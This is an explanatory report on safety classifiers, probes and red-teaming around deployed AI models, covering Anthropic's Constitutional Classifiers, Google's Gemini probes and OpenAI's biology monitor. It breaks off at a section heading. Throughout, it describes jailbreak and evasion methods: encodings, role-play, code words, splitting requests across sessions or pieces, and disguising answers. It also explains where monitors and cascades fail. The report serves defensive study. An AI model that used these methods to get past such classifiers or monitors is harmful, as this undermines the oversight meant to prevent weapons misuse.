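# Running safety filters on deployed AI models and testing them with internal and outside red teams

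## How safeguards surround a deployed model, and who tests them

Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid certain uses, including writing malware, running frauds and, above all, getting help with biological or chemical weapons. They enforce these rules with safeguards, which are measures that make a deployed model harder to misuse. The most basic safeguard is training the model to refuse, but this is not enough on its own because people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Developers therefore add safety classifiers, automated systems that score requests or answers for a defined kind of harm and are usually smaller than the main model. Such classifiers are now standard around the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

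Developers also have red teams attack the whole system. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Some red teams are the developer's own staff. Others come from hired firms, government institutes, or the public through a bug bounty, which offers payment for reported weaknesses.

### One request, from sign-up to ban

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards into three kinds in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Access safeguards keep dangerous people out of the system, system safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful help, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attacks change. Security engineers call this layering defence in depth, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* used the term in November 2026 for its mix of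 model training, blocking and monitoring.

Suppose a user wants help with an experiment that would make a virus more dangerous. Before the user can type anything, the developer checks whether the sign-up looks fraudulent and whether the connection comes from a country the company serves. These checks stop bulk fake accounts and careless users but do much less against resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one account that turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

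Account checks can also be used to lift restrictions. Under Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), organisations with a legitimate need can pass manual vetting to use models without being blocked by the classifiers. This access makes their credentials worth stealing, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets for leaked keys.

The request then goes to an input classifier, which can stop a plainly dangerous one before the main model processes it. The classifier is bad at catching dangerous requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic reported that a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but its members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the project. The group test-fired a guided rocket,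 apparently without success.

If the input classifier passes a request, the model may still refuse it because of its own refusal training. The model processes the whole conversation and can decline requests that no classifier was built to catch. But its refusals depend heavily on phrasing. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, put 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B, a freely downloadable Google model, in three wordings with the same intent. Over eight tries per request, the model answered 12 of the requests at least once in the wording that drew the most refusals and 340 in the wording that drew the fewest.

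An output classifier then reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it. An attacker can disguise a request, but the attack succeeds only if the answer contains the useful information. For this reason, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) combines a lightweight input measure, which stops many attacks at the first attempt, with a second reading of the answer outside the conversation that produced it, meant to catch the rest. This worked much better on one of the two models tested than on the other. Output classifiers also miss answers that are harmless individually but harmful when combined, and they have trouble with dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses.

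The developer can review stored conversations later with stronger but slower classifiers, because no user is waiting. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries account by account, which reveals influence campaigns and other misuse visible only across many exchanges. This review happens too late to block the answers it examines. It also requires logs, and some customers use services that keep none.

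The last step is to close the account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Determined operators can regain access after a ban. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research, and investigators traced it to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and rerouted the platform's biology requests to other, more permissive models. A strong filter at one company may therefore just shift requests to another company's model.

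Six layers provide fewer than six separate chances to catch a bad request, because the layers tend to fail on the same requests. Karne also ran seven classifiers over the 647 requests. With the wording that drew the most answers from the model, every classifier caught the requests the model refused more often than the ones it answered, by a factor of between 1.1 and 6.4. At the same overall rate of false alarms, all seven combined did worse than the best one alone. These were openly available classifiers, not the private ones that large developers run. But Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, likewise found that figures for single layers understated both the attacks that got through an assembled stack and the harmless requests it refused.

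### What a flag sets off

A classifier only produces a score, so the developer sets a threshold and rules for handling exchanges that score above it. The simplest response is a refusal. If the output classifier flags an answer while the model is writing it, the system can cut the answer off. It can also fall back to a less capable model, which can still help with harmless questions but is less able to help with harmful ones. Anthropic can also add instructions that steer Claude's reply when a classifier detects signs of spam or malware. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, compared outright blocking with milder responses, such as warning the model or rewriting its answer. Blocking made replies safer but left considerably fewer useful ones, and the milder responses did better overall.

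OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a system in which a blocked answer triggers an automated review and, if necessary, a human one. The company may then suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

The company must have a written policy, set in advance, on what counts as harmful, and a narrow policy will let some worrying work through. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices from obtaining known weapons, so it did little to stop two researchers who were redesigning toxins and venoms with Claude's help. The company concluded that no classifier can reliably detect intent in work this technical, and that the strongest biological capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

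The classifier then needs both harmful and harmless training data. Its recall, the share of harmful exchanges it catches, can depend more on this data than on anything else about the classifier. Karne started with a classifier that caught 24% of the harmful requests the model answered. Training it on all three wordings of harmful requests, together with harmless requests in matching wordings, raised recall to 89%. A more common way to reduce false alarms, training on harmless requests that look harmful, erased the gains on other test sets.

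Computing costs and delay limit these safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and users notice when inspection delays an answer. Some developers use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and a more compute-intensive one examines only what the first one flags. A linear probe is a classifier that needs very little compute because it reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) instead of the text itself. Reducing compute can weaken protection. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its production classifiers were smaller than the ones red teamers had attacked in a public challenge, and so might be less robust.

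### The threshold and the base rate

Harmful requests are rare, which makes a classifier's threshold hard to set. If a service handles a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05% will catch about 9.5 of the harmful ones. It will also flag about 500 harmless exchanges, so under 2% of its flags will be correct.

Nothing is wrong with this classifier. Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on them produces far more flags than the harmful exchanges can. Moving the threshold changes both numbers at once, as in these equally invented figures:

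| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught, of 10 | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.005% | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 9.9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches, on average, 0.4 more harmful exchanges and adds 4,500 false positives. That would make no sense for spam, but a developer might accept it for a weapon that could kill thousands, or might deliberately block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. The right threshold also depends on what happens when an exchange is flagged. Five hundred unnecessary refusals in a million exchanges are a nuisance, but 500 automatic bans would shut out hundreds of innocent customers, which is a good reason to have someone review a case before closing the account.

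Karne set every classifier to a false-positive rate of 1%, which would produce 10,000 false positives in the hypothetical service. Even at 10%, the text-reading classifiers let through more than a third of the requests that the model refused in the plainest wording but answered in a softer one. A high refusal rate also means little by itself, since a model that refused everything would have the highest rate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduced a public index that credits models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

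Developers seldom publish counts from real traffic, but a mistake at Anthropic led to one set, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from about 50,000 people using its human feedback platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Anthropic later ran another Claude model over the human side of all 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about nine per million exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse, only a handful of possibly dual-use conversations. The contractors were not a representative sample of the public, and the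 reviewing model may have missed some misuse.

### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

A capability test measures what help a model could give a malicious user if it had no safeguards. Testers often run it on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because refusals would hide the ability they want to measure. A safeguard test measures how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to get that help from the system as released to the public.

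People easily confuse tests of a model's abilities with tests of its safeguards, especially when a test goes wrong. In 2026, Claude models got into real computer systems during three cybersecurity evaluations because a third party's test environment was still connected to the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the models were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards. The incidents were therefore evidence of what the models could do and how badly someone had configured the test, but not of how well the filters work for ordinary users.

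An estimate of risk needs both kinds of result. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to combine them. Red teamers estimate how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, and the developer combines that estimate with capability results and assumptions about likely attackers to model how much misuse the safeguards would prevent. By this reasoning, a filter that is easy to bypass may matter little if the model behind it is weak. For example, one researcher whom Anthropic investigated spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. Classifiers on the stronger models had limited the researcher to the company's weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical.

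### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff know the system best. They can see the classifier's rules and scores, and they can retry an attack an hour after a fix. But they work for a company that wants to release the product, so Anthropic lists outside testers alongside its own, including the British institute, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the research organisation METR.

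Specialist firms sell experience from testing many models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, and the firm keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how another firm, Scale AI, agrees on what counts as a violation before testing starts, then scores the request and the answer separately, so that refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Some outside testers also publish comparisons that a developer might not have chosen to pay for. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and broke two of them for less than $300 each, while the other two held.

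Both internal and outside red teams have trouble finding the right expertise for biology. Most skilled attackers cannot tell whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and most biologists have no practice in attacking models. OpenAI pairs attackers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests.

Bounty programs draw a variety of participants, and the developer pays them only for results. Anthropic's payments ranged from $1,500 to $26,000 in 2025. Government institutes can use secret information in their tests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run tests on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publishes selected results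 and does not certify models as safe.

The newest kind of tester is a program. In October 2026 Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run since April against its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the program beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Automation therefore makes thorough testing much faster to repeat, but it does not make it more independent, since the attacker, the classifiers and the comparison were all Anthropic's.

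| Tester | Knowledge of the system | Domain expertise | Independence | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Full | Varies, often with outside advisers | Lowest | Salaries | Findings stay in the company |
| Hired firms | Whatever the contract grants | Strong on attacks, weaker on science | Partial, since the developer pays | Fees | The contract usually governs publication |
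| Bounty participants | Little | Very uneven | Free in method, but the developer judges the entries | Payment per valid finding | Hardest to control |
| Government institutes | Depends on the developer's cooperation | Strongest on national security | No commercial tie, but reliant on access | Public money | Confidential methods, selective publication |
| Automated attackers | Whatever the operator supplies | Needs expert questions and grading | That of the operator | Computing, after the cost of building | Easy to keep in house |

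### From a finding to a repair

In most repairs, staff first try to reproduce a reported weakness and then rate its severity. Reproducing it takes some care because a model may answer the same prompt differently on the next try, and a confident answer may be useless. To rate severity, Anthropic weighs how widely people know of the jailbreak, how much of its ability the model keeps and how many questions the jailbreak opens up. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic also considers the effort each possible fix would take and its effect on honest users. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company published a draft scale for these ratings in July 2026, meant to help companies and governments discuss jailbreaks.

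Anthropic estimated in 2025 that adjusting a classifier to stop a reported jailbreak can often take one to ten days, while an attack that exposes a fundamental flaw may require a new design and weeks or months of work. For the faster fix, developers use a language model to generate variations on the jailbreak, then train the classifier on them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training on material from the first half of the period cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though getting it into production could take days. When a classifier blocks too much, the work starts with the written rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic staff revised these rules, produced new training data, retrained the classifier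 and checked it again.

Retesting has to cover harmless requests as well as the old attacks. The quick retraining that stopped nearly all the later attacks also raised false positives from 17.9% to 21.5% on some test sets, such as one of advanced biology questions.

After release, the developer monitors live traffic and the forums and markets where people trade jailbreaks. Even with this monitoring, Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. The AI Security Institute proposes that developers use such monitoring to continually update an estimate of risk, and strengthen the safeguards or change the deployment if the estimate rises too high.

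## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: from prototype to production

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate their training data. Between early 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic published figures on the cost, refusals and known weaknesses of several versions, so readers can see what each change gained.

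### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the constitution used for chemical weapons. The forbidden part covers obtaining, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting round the checks on buying them. The allowed part is much longer. It lists ordinary chemistry, such as how soap and batteries work, everyday tasks, and some harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, which this classifier is not meant to catch. Without the allowed part, the classifier would refuse far more harmless questions, because it could learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious.

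A helpful-only model then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Even this model occasionally refuses, so another model removes the refusals. Software multiplies the remaining examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic adds harmless questions from contractors. If a new danger appears, staff can amend the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real ones. However, Sharma and colleagues warned that training on poor synthetic attacks may make a classifier worse.

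The last step is to fine-tune language models on this data, which means training existing models a little further for a specific task. The original design had an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier read the answer without seeing the request. After every token, it scored how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, so that the system could cut off a harmful answer early. Sharma and colleagues ran about 10,000 attacks and checked what a user would have seen before each cut-off. In 1.17% of the attacks, harmful information would already have reached the user.

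### The prototype and the public challenge

The early results come from two systems. The first was a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to attack it, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded in what Anthropic estimates was more than 3,000 hours of attempts, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's answer to count. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

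Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version from a smaller model. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Human attackers had not tested this version, though they had tested the earlier one, which was too restrictive to sell.

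Anthropic then ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, inviting anyone to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the research, 339 people got past at least the first question, and the attacks took a total of about 3,700 hours. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did over the next two. The most successful methods included encodings, role-play and code words. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid out $55,000.

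The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told entrants when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions, and Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week. Even so, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that each of the four winners needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Entrants who had already gotten through seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth.

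The winning answers were also less detailed than an unguarded model's. Anthropic checked each one against a list of details that unguarded answers usually contain. Across the eight questions, they had about 70% as many of these details as unguarded answers, though on one question they had slightly more. Much of the gap probably arose because entrants moved on as soon as they passed, so a more patient attacker might have got more detail.

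Sharma and colleagues used a calculation to show why missing details matter. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps and one failure ruins it. If an unguarded model gives a novice a 95% chance of success at each step, the chance of completing all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Their best attacker got full detail on 60% of the questions. They assumed that the attacker got half the detail on the rest, and that a novice with half the detail has a 50% chance of success at a step. The chance of success at each step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and all 50 succeed about twice in a million attempts. Real projects are more forgiving because a person who fails at a step can ask again, so the calculation illustrates the principle rather than estimating the risk.

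### The first deployment, in May 2025

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic launched with the classifiers in place. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and its *Activating ASL3 protections* presented the step as a precaution. The classifiers were meant only to prevent sustained help with a weapons project, and above all universal jailbreaks. Single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent, were outside their scope.

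This narrow aim rests on Anthropic's assumption that a novice attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, a jailbreak that works on only one question, or for only one day, does limited harm, and fixing jailbreaks quickly matters as well as having a strong filter. Anthropic admitted it was somewhat unsure of this, because someone might get a good plan in a short session and carry it out without further help.

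In tests before release, the new classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had extracted substantial detail in earlier bounty testing. The prototype, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack, blocked 93.1%. The comparison probably overstates the new classifiers' advantage, because the attackers had never faced them and could not adapt. The new classifiers also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. On two public tests of hazardous biology, they blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions. Anthropic had not aimed for 100% on these tests because neither includes the most dangerous material.

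During these tests, Anthropic offered a new bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the unreleased classifiers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes how invited researchers attacked the classifiers on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until 18 May and then on Claude Opus 4. Broader and more detailed jailbreaks earned more. Anthropic estimated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours for a top-rated jailbreak would earn about $520 an hour, and said it might pay more if it found that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere.

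The bounty and other red-teaming turned up several working jailbreaks, most of which produced badly degraded answers. Anthropic had a remedy for each, mainly quick retraining on variations of the jailbreak. However, it tested this method on attacks made against the old classifier, so the test did not show how long a retrained one would hold up once attackers began to work around it. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the American and British government teams built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic then used to improve its safeguards.

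### Split requests and disguised answers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks exposed, both caused by judging requests and answers separately. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and has the model put it together, so the input classifier checks only the pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer with code words, metaphors or an encoding. The output classifier then checks text that appears to be about something innocent, without the request that explains the code.

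Both methods usually make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, first in plain wording and then under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's accuracy even less.

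Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then reads the answer alongside it, a batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. A split request often becomes visible once the model starts to reassemble it, and the reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the request that set it up. The existing input classifier worked well on the whole exchange without special training.

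To compare the designs, Anthropic counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about 4.2 vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. So far, the explanation of why the exchange classifier should work is better evidence for it than these counts.

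### A probe on every exchange

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced because it used a larger model to check answers. To bring the cost down, Anthropic built a cascade, in which a first stage checks every exchange and passes some on to a second. The first stage cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost was 1/3 + 0.1, or 43%, of running the second stage on everything. Newer models and better engineering lowered the cost further, making the cascade 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. A flag leads only to a second check, so Anthropic could set the first stage's threshold low without annoying users. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first detects biology as a topic, while Anthropic's targets jailbreaks.

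The first stage accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost, so the next saving had to come from there. Most of its work duplicated the main model's. In a 2025 sample of Claude traffic, the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, all of which the main model has to process anyway. A linear probe reuses that processing. At each token t, it calculates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

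pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is a list of the model's activations at that token. Training sets a weight in w for every activation, plus a constant b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results and b to get a raw score, zₜ = w · aₜ + b, which the function σ converts into a probability. Anthropic used activations from all the model's layers because probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks. For an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

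A single odd token can produce a high raw score in a harmless text. During training, Anthropic therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Now only a run of suspicious tokens raises the score much. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer ones let more attacks through. In live use, the system replaces the window with a moving average that gives older tokens progressively less weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

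The training labels caused a different problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before the exchange is over. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them goes on to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probability for the shared paragraph towards 50%, since half the exchanges that begin this way have the label "harmful". Anthropic therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe itself scored as most harmful:

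loss = Σₜ cₜ × ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where cₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

In this formula, y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), ℓ is a standard penalty for a wrong probability, and the weights cₜ add up to 1. Because the weights grow exponentially with the score, a token with a score of 3 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −5. The probe can then give the harmless paragraph a low score with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later becomes harmful. The formula rightly penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange heavily, because the filter's first flag can cut off the rest of an answer. The probe let through more attacks when Anthropic left out the smoothing, the weighting or both.

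In the system that Anthropic described in January 2026, the probe runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision uses both raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gave a score of 2 and the classifier gave −3, the final score would be −0.25, which is below a threshold of zero, so the exchange would go through. Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their scores for the same attacks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and together they let through fewer attacks than either did alone. The classifier also corrects the probe's tendency to flag harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier does.

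It is less clear whether probes are harder to fool than ordinary classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that they are, since an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal activations. An earlier study by some of the same researchers (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*) suggested that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. It also pointed out the risk that, in any cascade, a request that reliably fools the low-compute first stage never reaches the stronger second one.

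### Shadow deployment and the four systems compared

Anthropic used a shadow deployment to measure how often the new system would refuse real users. In a shadow deployment, a new filter scores live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but does not block anything. The system ran this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of exchanges. This method shows how a filter would affect real customers better than an artificial test set can, and does so without inconveniencing them. It reveals little about robustness, because attackers have no reason to work around a filter that is not yet blocking them.

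| System | Added computing cost (older pair = 100) | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe plus classifier (January 2026) | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

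The clearest result is the reduction in compute. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as the main model, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals from that version's rate of 0.38%. Compared with the older pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

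Two published abstracts of *Constitutional Classifiers++* give different figures. The one on the conference's website gives a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 red-teaming queries. These figures are for the two-stage cascade, described there as the production system. The abstract that Cunningham and colleagues published in the conference proceedings matches the full paper, with a 40-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

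### How much the red-teaming proves

The rate of vulnerabilities found fell nearly fourfold, from 13 in 695,000 queries to one in 198,000, but the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, one would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, the probability of finding one or none with a filter no better than the old one is e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%. Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, which is estimated from only 13 cases, raises that probability to about 15%.

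There is no real evidence that the final design improves on the two-stage cascade. At the cascade's rate, attackers would be expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities, and they would find one or none about half the time. The evidence of improvement over the older pair is stronger for the three later systems together, all of which read whole exchanges. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large from the older pair would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The results therefore support judging requests and answers together more strongly than they support the final design.

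All these calculations assume that only the filter changed, but Anthropic also changed the bounty before testing the cascade and the final system. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes, which should have helped or motivated them. Other changes could have lowered the measured rate. Anthropic paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, although six answers out of eight still count as a high-risk vulnerability. It also stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance, which may have led people to send more queries for each serious attempt. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

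The time attackers needed also does not show clearly which system is most robust. Attackers took 30 hours to find the final system's one vulnerability, and Cunningham and colleagues note that no other system had gone as long before its first vulnerability was found. But attackers on the cascade needed 33 hours on average, and the only universal attack on the plain exchange classifier took 100 hours.

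No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade with the detail of an unguarded model. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, though the experts needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. The paper gives no comparable expert result for the final system. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic presented that system, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's own automated attacker has since outperformed its bounty hunters, so thousands of hours of manual testing provide less reassurance now than in 2025.

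A strong classifier can also fail because of the software around it. During the first bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that a bug was letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that such bugs can themselves amount to jailbreaks, and recommended testing the whole system end to end. The wrong setting that left contractors' traffic unfiltered until April 2026 was the same kind of failure.

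### Google's probes on long and unfamiliar traffic

Anthropic's published comparison of probes and classifiers used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens. Google's Gemini models accept prompts about fifty times as long, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes at that length. The Google DeepMind researchers were building a filter to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short texts, then tested them on other kinds of traffic, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

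Simple probes that average scores over the whole text fail on such prompts because the harmful part barely affects the average. A 300-token request makes up one three-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt. A probe can instead use the highest score anywhere in the text, but then a long harmless text has many more chances to set it off. One probe of this type missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. As a compromise, Google's preferred probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

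| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 48% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 14% | 75% |
| Google's preferred probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 42% | 1.2% | 11% |
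| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 9% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 0.7% | 20% |

Google's design therefore largely solved the problem of length without any long training examples. Training a more conventional probe on long texts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs found similar solutions.

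Of the four probes, the one with a moving average is the most similar to Anthropic's, and it flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Anthropic's probe would not necessarily do the same, because it reads every layer of the model instead of one and is trained differently. Google had also chosen a harder subject, since attackers and defenders in cybersecurity ask very similar questions. Still, a false-alarm rate measured on one kind of traffic may not predict the rate on another.

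Even the preferred probe missed many unfamiliar attacks, including about a quarter of those that built up over several turns and 42% of those that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. This was partly because Google set the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, also missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

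Google, like Anthropic, got its lowest error rate by combining a probe with a language model, though the margins of error were wide. Google's probe clears prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest, about 8% of the total. In Anthropic's system, every exchange that the probe flags gets a second check. Google has since added probes against cyberattacks to public versions of Gemini. Its published tests cover only requests, so they do not show whether these probes could stop a harmful answer partway through, as Anthropic's system does.

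## OpenAI's biology monitor and its testing by the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's filter against biological weapons, which it calls a monitor, has two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether an exchange concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers) compares the exchange with a written policy and determines whether the user may see the answer. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked the monitor using inside access that ordinary users don't have.

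### The first version, on o3

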